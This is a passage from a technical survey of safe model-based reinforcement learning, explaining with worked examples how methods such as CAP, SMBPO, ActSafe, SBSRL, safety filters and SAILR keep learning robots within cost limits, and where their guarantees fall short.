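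The update doesn't solve the exploration problem either. When the pessimistic robot takes the third route, its observed cost equals its budget of 1 in every episode, so κ never changes and the robot keeps taking that route.

In the experiments, the adjusted penalty nevertheless worked well. Ma and colleagues first used 100 random grids of 64 squares, where one move in five could slip in a random direction. CAP computed 30 policies in each grid, and none exceeded the limit, while a learner without a penalty computed about ten unsafe policies per grid. CAP also earned nearly the same reward as that learner. The theorem cannot explain this result, because with δ = 0.05 its formula would require a κ of about 10.3, while CAP starts looking for a first value at 10 and halves it until the linear program has a solution. According to the appendix, the first policy may therefore violate the constraint,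 and this is why CAP's average reward at the start exceeded the best safe policy's.

The harder tests were a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit and a racing car that must never skid. The table compares the adjusted weight with fixed weights, after 100 episodes for the runner and 200 for the car.

| Weight κ | Runner: reward | Runner: cost (limit 152) | Runner: unsafe episodes | Car: reward | Car: cost (limit 0) | Car: unsafe episodes |
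|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184 |

Fixing the weight at 1 led to fewer unsafe episodes than adjusting it in both tasks, but also less reward. The adjustment therefore gives up spare safety to gain performance, as its update rule would suggest. Its advantage is that nobody has to know the right weight in advance. Model-free PPO with a multiplier needed a million steps to match CAP's reward on the runner, ten times as many as CAP, and had 108 unsafe episodes in that time.

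### Heavy penalties for danger in the near future

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) consider the stricter requirement that the agent never enter certain unsafe states. The designer lists these states, such as those in which a robot has fallen over. The agent must also avoid states from which an accident is inevitable, such as when the robot is rolling towards a wall too fast to stop. The main assumption is that the accident follows within H⋆ steps of entering any such state. For a car, H⋆ is the time it takes to brake to a halt, so a planner that looks that far ahead can avoid these states.

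Their algorithm, SMBPO, treats an unsafe state as permanent and gives a reward of −P at every step from then on. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one as long as

P > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H⋆ − r_max.

The inequality compares the best unsafe plan, which earns r_max until the accident, with the worst safe plan, which earns r_min forever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, P must exceed 0.11 if accidents follow within 10 steps, 1.7 if they follow within 100, and 151 if they follow within 500. A fixed penalty failed for the two-route robot, but it is enough here because the robot here does not have to use up part of a budget. If the environment is deterministic, as the proof assumes, any penalty above the threshold rules out every unsafe action.

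With a learned model, the guarantee requires a set of predicted next states that always contains the true one. Thomas and colleagues call such a model calibrated, which is a stricter requirement than having error bars that are right as often as claimed. The planner judges each action by the worst next state in the set. If at least one action's worst-case value is no lower than the value of earning r_min forever, the theorem guarantees that the planner's preferred action is safe. Far from the recorded data, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this condition, and the theorem then provides no guarantee.

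The program differs from this in two ways. It averages over the networks instead of taking the worst prediction, because the worst case seemed to hinder exploration. The networks also supply only a handful of predicted points, which in a continuous space will almost never include the exact next state.

On four simulated walking and running tasks, with five runs each, SMBPO used imagined trajectories of ten steps. It earned at least as much reward as four model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. MBPO without the penalty learned about as quickly but with more violations. Raising P reduced violations further but slowed learning. The assumption about short horizons suits falling robots and braking cars, but not cases where an early detour makes it inevitable that a battery will run out hours later.

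### Whether disagreement measures the error

CMBPO uses ensemble disagreement to decide how far to trust the model, and CAP uses it to set the penalty in its camera-based version. The disagreement should be larger where the model is more wrong, and a safety guarantee also requires it to be large enough to cover the model's error.

Singh tested both properties on the published model from a method that trains walking robots entirely on the model's predictions and subtracts disagreement from the reward. Disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps (1 is a perfect ordering), but it was far too small. An error bar of one standard deviation should contain the true value 68% of the time. Error bars based on disagreement contained it 16% of the time for a single step and 4.6% over 100 steps. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 for one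 step and by 31 over 100.

The design is part of the cause. The five networks share most of their layers, so 89% of the parameters in each are identical and they tend to make the same mistakes. The code also feeds their average prediction back to all of them, which keeps their predictions from diverging as an imagined trajectory gets longer. Feeding each network its own predictions instead raised the coverage over 100 steps to 33%.

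A constant weight such as κ could correct a shortfall that was the same everywhere. CAP's penalty adds up one-step errors, so the factor of 6.6 matters more to it than the factor of 31. Methods that use disagreement to estimate the total error of a long trajectory need a different correction for each length. Singh fitted such corrections on nine of the ten recorded episodes and checked them on the tenth. The narrow error bars then had about the right coverage, but bars of two standard deviations contained the truth only 84% of the time over 100 steps, instead of 95%. Large errors, which are the most likely to cause an accident, were therefore still more common than the bars implied. On episodes that a model had never seen, the corrections worked in only 72 of 180 checks. Singh tested only one robot and one way of walking, and did not train a policy to measure the harm from miscalibration.

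Ranking can also fail. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied models of the kind Dreamer uses, on four simulated control tasks with five training runs each. They started imagined trajectories of 50 steps from unusual states. Disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the distance between the imagined and true body positions kept growing. The imagined trajectories were drifting towards familiar states, whether or not the real robot would have reached them. The model also overestimated rewards. The study did not measure costs, but if the familiar states are also safe, the same drift would make the model underestimate cost when its uncertainty penalty has faded. Berger and colleagues doubt that a better uncertainty estimate alone can solve this, and suggest changing how the latent model works.

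*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that disagreement had a correlation of 0.68 with prediction error near the behaviour of the policy trained for the task, but only 0.03 under random actions. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) questions the use of disagreement in another family of robot models, which predict features from a vision network that stays fixed during training. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still depends on such estimates when it extends its safety proof to learned rewards and costs, because it assumes that the models for both are calibrated. The evidence for that assumption is weakest outside the familiar data, and optimising for reward tends to lead the agent there.

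## Planning against every plausible model

CAP's penalty keeps an agent safe only if it is at least as large as the model's error everywhere, and disagreement between neural networks does not ensure that. A more direct approach, which AlwaysSafe uses in finite problems, is to let the agent run a policy only if it meets the budget in every model that fits the data. With C(π, m) for the expected cost of policy π in model m, the condition is

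max over plausible models m of C(π, m) ≤ d.

If the true environment is one of the plausible models, the policy is safe in it.

Suppose the two-route robot has three plausible models, in which the fast route causes two, three or four bumps. If the robot plans with the average of the three, it takes the fast route one time in three, and its expected cost is 1.33 if the route really causes four bumps. If it plans for the worst model, it takes the fast route one time in four, and its expected cost stays within the budget of 1 under all three models, but its expected reward falls from 6 to 5.5.

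Inflating the cost of each uncertain step can be more cautious than planning against every plausible model. Suppose the robot's wheels pull to one side, but it does not know which, and its route passes one chair on the left and another on the right. It will bump into one chair but not both, so the worst case is one bump, which is within a budget of one. A penalty for the possible bump at each chair brings the total to two, which rules the route out.

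Continuous problems have infinitely many plausible models, and the agent has to find the worst one for every policy it considers. It also needs a set of models that provably contains the true one.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model of an unknown function that gives an estimate and an error bar at every point. It starts from a prior guess and a *kernel*, a formula for how similar the function's values at two points should be. Each measurement pulls the estimate towards the measured value and narrows the error bar, most strongly at nearby points.

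Suppose the robot is learning how far it slides when it brakes at different speeds. The designer sets a length scale, which is the change in speed over which they expect the sliding distance to change noticeably. Before the robot has any data, its estimate has a standard deviation of 1 at every speed. It then measures the slide at one speed, with a measurement noise of 0.1. With a common bell-shaped kernel, the standard deviation falls to 0.10 at that speed, to 0.80 one length scale away and to 0.99 two length scales away. If the designer sets the length scale too long, the error bars will be too narrow.

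To model a robot's movements, one can use a separate Gaussian process for each of the n numbers that describe its state. The safety proofs assume that the true function is not too irregular, as measured by a quantity that depends on the kernel, and that the designer knows an upper limit B on this quantity. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, then use error bars of β standard deviations, where

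β = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(n/δ)) ).

Here γ is the most information the measurements so far could have provided about the function. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function lies within these error bars at every point and in every episode. With B = 1, n = 4, δ = 0.05 and γ = 10, β is about 6.5, so the bars are much wider than the usual two standard deviations. For smooth kernels, γ grows slowly, and the bars still shrink as data comes in.

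### Why the agent has to enlarge the safe set on purpose

A worst-case limit can keep the agent from learning what it needs to improve. Suppose the robot knows a slow route that earns 4 without bumps. Driving through a gap between two chairs would earn 9 but requires a sharp turn at speed, and in the worst plausible model the robot skids into both chairs. The robot could practise the turn in an open corner of the room, on a loop that earns 1 and cannot cause a bump.

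If the robot always picks the most rewarding policy in the safe set, it takes the slow route in every episode and never practises. Optimism about reward does not help, because the loop's reward is already known. The loop is useful only for the information it gives about a policy outside the safe set. Each loop earns 3 units less reward than the slow route, so if 20 loops are enough to show that the gap is safe, the robot loses 60 units in total by practising. The gap then earns 5 more per episode than the slow route, so the robot makes up the loss in 12 episodes.

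OptPess-LP avoids a similar trap by adding a reward bonus that makes the agent take the uncertain route in a small share of episodes. The agent can't do this when the limit applies at every step, or when it has to choose among deterministic controllers without mixing them. In those cases, it has to enlarge the safe set deliberately.

### Certifying terrain cell by cell

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) separates the search for safe behaviour from the search for reward. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, is for an agent such as a Mars rover on a grid. Where each move leads is known in advance, but the safety and reward of each cell are not. Every cell the agent enters must have a safety score of at least h.

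In the first phase, the agent certifies cells as safe. It assumes that the safety score changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the lower end of the error bar at a certified cell is l, a cell at distance x is safe whenever l − Lx ≥ h. The agent must also be able to reach the new cell from certified cells and return to them. To certify more cells, the agent goes to the certified cell with the widest error bar, among those that might help to certify others, and takes a measurement there. In the second phase, it searches optimistically for reward, but only within the certified cells.

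An agent that certifies everything can waste many steps on cells it will never need. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test for stopping early. The agent plans as if it could enter every cell that might be safe, assuming the highest plausible rewards outside the certified region and the lowest plausible rewards inside it. If the best plan stays inside that region, certifying more cells cannot increase the reward, so the agent moves on to the second phase.

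They prove that the agent stays safe with high probability and ends up close to the best safe reward. Without early stopping, the certified region also eventually includes every cell the agent could safely reach if it knew the safety scores to within a small tolerance.

The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the two phases but replaces the Gaussian process with local averages. For each cell, the algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, averages all measurements within a distance λ. It stores running sums, so adding a measurement takes the same small amount of computation however many came before.

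The drawback is an error that more data cannot remove, because the safety score may differ by up to Lλ within the averaging distance. In the experiments on a grid of 400 cells, Lλ is 0.08. With the other settings used there, the error bar is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08. The theorem then allows the final policy to lose more than 16 units of discounted reward, out of a possible 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. There is also no proof that the certified region grows as far as it safely could.

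On a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain, CoLSAFE-MDP finished its first phase in 0.79 seconds of computing time, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP. SNO-MDP also broke the safety constraint once. This does not contradict its theorem, which allows a small chance of failure and requires the setting for the error bars' width to grow with the data. Murali and colleagues kept this setting fixed and chose its value themselves, because the published settings did not reproduce the earlier results. CoLSAFE-MDP had no violations, but it is more cautious and needs more steps to enlarge its safe region.

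### ActSafe's safe set of policies

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, apply the two-phase design to continuous problems in which the agent has to learn how its actions change the state. ActSafe, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, limits expected total cost. Its safe set contains whole policies instead of cells. The proof assumes that

- the next state is a smooth function of the state and action, plus Gaussian noise;
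- the designer knows the limit B for this function, as well as the reward and cost functions;
- the agent starts with at least one safe policy.

The plausible models are all the functions that have stayed within the error bars in every episode so far. The agent adds a policy π to the safe set if the set already contains a similar policy π′ for which

(worst plausible cost of π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

D is an upper limit on how much the costs of the two policies can differ. Suppose their actions differ by at most Δ, each step costs at most 1, and a change in action changes the step's cost and the next state by at most the same amount. Then, for small Δ,

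D ≤ H · (Δ + HΔ/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 100 steps and σ = 0.1, this is about 100,000 · Δ. If π′ leaves two units of the budget unused, the agent can add policies whose actions differ from those of π′ by up to 0.00002. Changing an action by 1 would take about 50,000 such expansions, even if every policy along the way left as much room. As and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to evaluate in continuous problems. They use it mainly to show that an agent enlarges its safe set by reducing its uncertainty about policies already in the set.

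ActSafe therefore ignores reward in its first phase. In each episode, it runs the safe policy whose path could have the most total uncertainty, measured by summing the model's standard deviations along the path. The robot in the example would drive the practice loop. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward within the safe set.

The proof of safety requires only that the true function be among the plausible models. The argument for performance relies on the limited amount of information that measurements can provide about a smooth function. If the agent keeps choosing the most uncertain safe policy, the uncertainty about every safe policy must eventually become small. Worst-case costs are then close to true costs, so policies similar to the safe ones also pass the test, and the process repeats with the larger safe set.

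As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode's policy is safe. After enough episodes, the agent's policy also earns within ε of the best policy it could have reached in j expansions if it had known all costs to within ε. Apart from other constants and slowly growing terms, the required number of episodes is proportional to

(j + 1) · H⁶/ε².

When H is 100 steps, H⁶ is a trillion. The theorem shows that a finite number of episodes is enough, but it can't be used to estimate how many a robot needs in practice.

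The agent may also never reach the best policy. Suppose a robot knows how to pass a pillar on the left, but passing on the right would earn more reward. Any gradual change from one policy to the other goes through policies that hit the pillar. If these exceed the budget, the robot never switches to passing on the right, however much data it collects.

### LAMBDA and the version of ActSafe for neural networks

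*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) combined a worst-case constraint with a neural world model two years before ActSafe. Its method, LAMBDA, keeps an approximate probability distribution over the network's weights, draws a few models from it, and simulates the policy in each. LAMBDA uses the highest reward estimate as the objective and requires the highest cost estimate to stay within the budget.

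A policy's true cost can exceed the highest of a few estimates, even if the sampling is perfect. In that case, the true cost behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, so it is higher than all of five samples one time in six, and higher than all of 30 samples one time in 31. Optimisation makes this more likely, because it tends to select policies whose costs are underestimated.

LAMBDA learned from camera images on six Safety Gym tasks. It was the only method compared that met the limit on all six at the end of training, although it failed to learn one of them, pushing a box to a target. A version that averaged five sampled models instead of taking the highest estimates found policies that were less safe and earned less reward. In the 2022 paper, As and colleagues only conjectured that combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost would improve exploration. They left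 safety during learning as an open question.

ActSafe answers that question in theory, but its version for neural networks differs from the algorithm in the theorem:

| Part of the method | In the theorem | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible models | All functions within the error bars of a Gaussian process | A small ensemble of latent world models |
| Worst-case cost | The exact maximum | Predicted cost plus a tuned weight times the ensemble's disagreement |
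| Safe set | Grows outwards from known safe policies | Any policy whose estimated worst-case cost is within budget |
| Starting point | At least one known safe policy | 200,000 steps of data collected without enforcing safety |

The worst-case constraint is again an inflated cost, like CAP's. The simpler safe set would still be safe if the true model were among the plausible ones and the agent could compute the exact maximum. But the set is no longer guaranteed to include the policies known to be safe at the start, so early on there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

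The warm-up takes 200 episodes of 1,000 steps, or 4% of the five million training steps. As and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee safety with a randomly initialised network and no prior knowledge. They argue that a designer could collect the first data under supervision, where violations do less harm. Results showing no violations after the warm-up do not cover this period.

ActSafe uses a log-barrier method to keep the policy within the cost limit. The method's guarantee requires unbiased estimates of the costs and their gradients, which a learned model may not provide. The barrier still helped. When a Lagrange multiplier method replaced it, the agent exceeded the limit during training, even after the same warm-up.

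On Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe violated the limit far less than LAMBDA, CPO and a variant of SafeDreamer, but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. These results are averages over ten runs.

Other experiments support a separate exploration phase. On three Safety Gym tasks that give the agent little or no reward until it is near its goal, ActSafe earned much more than a version that pursued reward from the start, though ActSafe exceeded the safety limit once. In a cart-pole task, where the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it, a million steps of exploration were enough for ActSafe, while an explorer without a safety limit needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because the limit confined it to a smaller region.

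### SBSRL tests each policy in sampled models

Vignola and colleagues, one of whom was first author on both ActSafe and LAMBDA, criticise how these methods handle the worst case. The exact maximum is generally intractable, so the programs use heuristics instead, and the original guarantees no longer apply. This is true of ActSafe even with Gaussian processes, because its program simulates a set of random trajectories and uses the highest cost among them.

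Their own method, SBSRL (Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning), has a theorem about a finite number of sampled models. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Before learning, it draws N complete functions from the Gaussian process. Each is one possible version of how the robot moves.
2. Before each episode, it clips every function to the current error bars. Wherever a function lies outside the bars, the agent moves it to the nearest edge.
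3. It runs only policies whose expected cost is at most d − m in all N functions, where m is a safety margin.

If N is large enough, at least one of the N functions is probably within a small distance ζ of the truth for every state and action. Clipping cannot move that function further from the truth, because the truth lies within the bars. A policy that passes the test in all N functions passes it in this one, and the margin covers the remaining difference from the truth.

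The required margin is

m = ζ · √n · H² · c / σ,

where n is the number of state dimensions, c is the highest cost of a single step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If each of the n predictions is off by at most ζ, the predicted next state is off by at most ζ√n. The noise blurs both the predicted and the true position into bell curves, which largely overlap if the error is small compared with σ. The error can therefore change the expected later cost, which is at most Hc, by no more than Hc · ζ√n/σ. Adding this up over H steps gives the margin.

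For a task with 100 steps, four state dimensions, a noise of 0.1 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the margin is 200,000 · ζ. The margin is at most 2 only if one of the sampled functions matches the true one to within 0.00001, a ten-thousandth of the noise, for every state and action.

How many samples does this take? Let e^(−φ) be the probability that a random function from a Gaussian process centred on zero stays within ζ of zero everywhere. For failure probability δ, the theorem requires about

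N = ln(1/δ) · e^(n(B²/2 + φ)).

Suppose B is 1 and the process has a standard deviation of 1 before any data. A random function drawn from this process has about an 8 in a million chance of being within 0.00001 of zero at any single point, and an even lower chance of staying that close everywhere. With n = 4 and δ = 0.05, the formula therefore requires more than 10²¹ samples. A designer can reduce this number by accepting a larger ζ, but a larger ζ also increases the margin.

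The theorem also needs a starting policy that stays under the budget by a margin in every model the prior allows. This requirement is stronger than ActSafe's, but it ensures that the agent always has a policy that passes the test. Every policy that passes, in any episode, is then safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. One δ covers the risk that the error bars don't contain the truth, and the other covers the risk that no sample is close enough.

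Sampling complete functions also makes a planner less likely to reject a route that would cause only one bump. ActSafe's plausible models include every function within the error bars, so one of them may have the wheels pull left at the first chair and right at the second. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process are smooth, so the pull seldom changes direction between similar situations.

### Exploration as a constraint

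SBSRL has no separate exploration phase. In each episode it maximises reward in the average model, subject to the safety test and a requirement that the model's standard deviations along the policy's predicted path add up to at least a set threshold.

In the earlier example, the robot can take the slow route as long as it still learns enough from it. When the total for the slow route falls below the threshold, the robot has to choose a more informative policy, so it drives the practice loop. Once it has shown that the gap is safe, it goes through the gap, which is also informative at first. When no safe policy reaches the threshold, exploration ends, and the robot drops the threshold and picks the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

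Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after finitely many episodes. The final policy is then within ε of the best policy that meets a tightened budget and is reachable through a continuous series of safe policies. The agent therefore can't reach a policy on the far side of the pillar here either.

The threshold in the theorem is very low. With 100 steps, a noise of 0.1, β = 6.5, ε = 1 and rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, exploration ends only when the standard deviations add up to less than 0.00008 over an episode. In the experiments, Vignola and colleagues treated the threshold as a constant to tune. They compared SBSRL on a pendulum swing-up task with two versions of ActSafe, one that explored for three episodes first and one that explored for five, with five runs for each. SBSRL reached good performance sooner.

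### How closely the SBSRL experiments follow the theorem

The implementations of SBSRL also depart from its theorem. With Gaussian processes, Vignola and colleagues use 30 samples, as ActSafe did. They acknowledge that the theorem can require a very large number, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. Their main experiments draw a new random error at every simulated step, as PETS does, instead of sampling complete functions. The theorem does not cover this method. The planner turns both constraints into fixed penalties, so it does not strictly enforce either.

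They also compared ways of sampling on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks. Drawing complete functions once and then clipping them, as in the theorem, earned about as much reward as drawing random errors at every step, and neither method violated the limit. Drawing new functions before every episode led to small violations on the cart-pole. These comparisons also used 30 samples, so they do not test the guarantee.

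For tasks with many state dimensions, SBSRL uses five neural networks and requires the policy to meet the limit in each. Vignola and colleagues describe this version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover, since there is no guarantee that at least one of the five networks is close to the truth. This version therefore has no stronger guarantee than the methods they criticise.

Their theorem is still an improvement, because a computer can simulate a policy in a finite list of models and check every cost, which it cannot do for infinitely many functions. With enough samples, an imperfect policy search would not affect safety, as long as the agent ran only policies that passed the check. It would affect the result about reward, which assumes that the search finds the best policy.

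### Planning with the average model alone

Several experiments removed the pessimism and required the policy to meet the limit only on average across the plausible models. The table shows the results for the pendulum, the cart-pole and a real model race car.

| Experiment | Runs | Limit enforced with pessimism | Limit enforced for the average only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe: pendulum and cart-pole, Gaussian processes | 5 | No cost above the limit | Unsafe during learning |
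| SBSRL: pendulum and cart-pole, Gaussian processes | 5 | Within the limit in every episode | Violations in both tasks |
| SBSRL: real race car, five networks | 3 | Within the limit throughout | Higher costs during training |

The pendulum had a limit on its speed, and the cart-pole had a limit on how far the cart could move from the centre. Both are simulated tasks with few state dimensions, where Gaussian processes work well. Even in these tasks, an accurate average prediction was not enough to keep the agent safe. Pessimism also left ActSafe with a lower final reward than the version without it.

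The race car had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres, with a controller that made 60 decisions per second. Its cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions, and the cost limit allowed light contact. Vignola and colleagues first trained the networks on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned on the track for 75 episodes, earned more reward than the original policy and stayed within the limit. The experiment had only three runs, and the version that used the average had higher costs but did not necessarily exceed the limit.

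The method also stayed within its limits on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid robot and a four-legged one, with 25 runs per task. It earned about as much reward as the version that used the average, so pessimism does not always reduce reward much. It also earned more than SOOPER, a method that relies on a known cautious policy. On the cart-pole, five networks were enough to stay within the limit, and larger ensembles left more of the budget unused and earned slightly less reward.

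## Fallback policies and safety filters around an existing learner

ActSafe and SBSRL make safety part of planning, so the planner must search for policies that pass a worst-case test. A designer can instead leave the learner unchanged and put a *safety filter* between it and the robot to check each action. The filter passes on the actions it can certify. Otherwise, it replaces the action or hands control to a fallback policy. The learner can then be any algorithm, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* that it could even be a student driver.

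### Filters that keep an escape plan

Suppose a robot rolls towards a wall at three squares per step, with seven free squares ahead, and can change its speed by one square per step. The learner proposes speeding up to four. The robot would then need 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 squares to stop and would hit the wall. At a speed of three, it needs only 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 squares. The filter therefore keeps the speed at three, the closest safe value to the one proposed.

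The filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger does this by solving a planning problem at every step. It looks for a sequence of N actions that

- keeps all predicted states within the constraints,
- ends in a set of states known to be safe, such as standing still, and
- starts with an action as close as possible to the learner's proposal.

The robot carries out only the first action, and the filter plans again at the next step. If it finds no plan then, the robot follows the rest of the last plan it found. That plan ends in the safe set, where a known controller takes over, so every action the filter allows leaves the robot with a plan to fall back on.

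This argument needs an accurate model, a terminal safe set and a controller that works inside that set. In the simplest version, the model is exact in a known region and plans must stay there. In the full version, the true path lies, with a chosen probability, inside a tube around the predicted path, and the plan must keep the whole tube within the constraints. If the robot may slide up to half a square further than predicted in each moving step, stopping from a speed of three can take 7.5 squares, so the filter now slows it to two. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) obtains such tubes from a Gaussian process and uses a terminal set to ensure that a safe action exists at every step.

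The filter can fail if the model assumptions are even slightly wrong. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, therefore add a second planning problem that allows constraint violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

A filter with too short a planning horizon is still safe, but it rules out useful behaviour that would also be safe. A robot moving at three squares per step needs a four-step plan to keep its speed for one step and then stop. With a horizon of three, the filter makes it brake even in an empty hall.

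### Certifying a region with a Lyapunov function

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, certify a region of states instead of planning an escape at each step. They use a *Lyapunov function* v, which is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, like the height of a bowl above its lowest point. If a policy lowers v at every step from every state with v ≤ c, a system that starts in that region stays there and approaches the target. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice for v.

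The true next state is uncertain, so they require the decrease to hold for the highest plausible value of v after the step. They check this on a grid. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, the check at each grid point is

(highest plausible next v) < v − Lτ,

where L limits how fast the change in v can vary from place to place. The margin Lτ covers the states between grid points. The agent can then explore within the region, and hand control to the certified policy whenever an exploratory action might take it outside. Measurements at the most uncertain safe points narrow the error bars, so more states pass the check and the region grows.

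The theory requires smooth, deterministic dynamics, a calibrated model, a suitable function v and an initial policy that is safe near the target. The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 grid points per dimension, the grid for a pendulum's angle and speed has 10,000 points, while the grid for a six-dimensional system has a trillion.

The practical version gives up the guarantee that the safe region grows as far as it can. It also fixes the error bars at two standard deviations, because the theorem's bars are too wide for efficient learning. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that this makes the decrease condition likely to hold at each state individually, but not at all states jointly. In their test, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum from 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. There is no separate proof of the policy's performance, since the theorem concerns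 only the size of the safe region.

### Whether a filter has to cost reward

A filter can keep the robot safe and still prevent it from learning the best safe behaviour, because the filter determines which data the learner receives. If the filter overestimates how far the robot slides, the robot never drives fast enough near the wall to correct the estimate. A learner that does not account for the filter may also keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the robot moves jerkily as control passes back and forth between the learner and the filter.

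Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, reply that a good enough filter does not reduce performance in the long run. They consider failures that must never happen. Let Ω be the largest set of non-failure states in which an agent can stay forever with certainty. An action is safe if every possible next state is in Ω. A *perfect filter* replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged.

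The learner trains with the filter as part of its environment. When it proposes an unsafe action, it observes the reward and next state that result from the replacement action. This makes the task an ordinary decision problem without a constraint, so an algorithm that converges on such problems also converges here. The filter doesn't change policies that use only safe actions, so the best safe policy is still available and earns the same reward. No other policy can earn more, because the robot carries out a safe policy whatever the learner proposes. If the learned policy is within ε of the optimum in the filtered environment, the policy the robot follows is within ε of the best safe policy. The filter has to stay in place after training because the learner may still propose unsafe actions.

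The result about reward depends on the second property of a perfect filter. A filter that inflates uncertain costs, or plans over too short a horizon, lacks this property and may block the best policy. The filter must also stay the same throughout training. A filter that becomes less cautious as data comes in changes the problem the learner is solving. The predictive filter's replacement action can also depend on a stored plan, not only on the current state.

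The kind of constraint matters too. With Gaussian noise, any action can lead to any state, so if any region counts as a failure, no action is certain to be safe. An expected-cost budget does not fit the definition either. In the two-route room, the best policy takes the fast route one time in three. A filter that checks each action separately must either allow that route, so the learner can take it every time, or block it, which reduces the reward from 6 to 4.

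Oh and colleagues tested learned approximations of a perfect filter, because computing one exactly is impractical beyond about six continuous dimensions and their tasks have more than 40. A simulated car had to reach a goal among pillars, or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a network's estimate of whether each state was safe. The other simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop.

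Over five runs per task, the simulating filter had no violations while the car learned. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or an unfiltered learner whose episodes ended at a violation. Both filtered learners earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered one. On the circle task, the simulating filter made learning much faster, probably because the car wasted less time on crashes. The filters were evidently permissive enough for these two tasks. However, they came from training in a simulator, and violations were counted only during the later training of the driving policy. The theorem does not cover how fast the learner converges.

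### SAILR and the interventions that have to disappear

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, measure what an imperfect filter costs. Their algorithm, SAILR, limits the probability of entering an unsafe state. It needs a backup policy that is safe from the starting position, and an estimate Q(s,a) of the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the backup. The filter intervenes when

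Q(s,a) − Q(s,backup) > η.

The left-hand side is the action's *advantage*, here the extra risk it adds compared with using the backup immediately. If a robot is already sliding into a wall and nothing can stop it, every action has zero advantage, so SAILR does not intervene. A threshold on the total risk would block every action without preventing the crash.

When the filter intervenes in SAILR, the backup policy takes over in the environment, but the learner's record of the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The learner again faces a problem without a constraint, so Wagener and colleagues can use standard PPO. Every state has at least one action that the filter allows, so an optimal policy for this problem never triggers the filter, and the designer can remove it after training. In simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training episodes as standard constrained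 methods.

With H as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), the reward guarantee is

R(π⋆) − R(π) ≤ 2H · P + ε.

Here ε is the learner's own error and P is the probability that the filter would at some point override the best policy π⋆, averaged over episode lengths. If H is 100 and rewards are at most 1 per step, the bound allows a loss of 2 out of a possible 100 when P is 1%, and a loss of all 100 when P is 50%.

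*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* objects that SAILR's guarantee depends on interventions vanishing, but that no condition ensures they do. Interventions on the learned policy do vanish if the learner finds an optimum. The missing condition is one that would keep P small, and P depends on the best policy and the filter. SAILR can optionally update its filter with new data, but the theorem does not show that this makes P small.

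P may be large even with exact knowledge. Suppose the designer tolerates a 5% chance of failure, the backup never fails, and a rewarding shortcut fails 1% of the time. With η = 0, the filter blocks the shortcut because it is riskier than the backup. Raising η to 0.01 lets the shortcut through, but with H = 100 the safety theorem then bounds the increase in the probability of failure only by ηH = 1, which is no guarantee.

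Wagener and colleagues conclude that any intervention-based method loses reward in proportion to how often it would override the best policy. This agrees with the result of Oh and colleagues, whose perfect filter never overrides a safe policy and so causes no such loss. The open question is whether a filter that starts out cautious can learn to stop blocking good behaviour.

### SOOPER's switching rule

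SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, updates its filter as its model improves. It starts with a cautious fallback policy from a simulator or recorded data, which must meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. At each step, the agent samples an action from the learner's policy and computes

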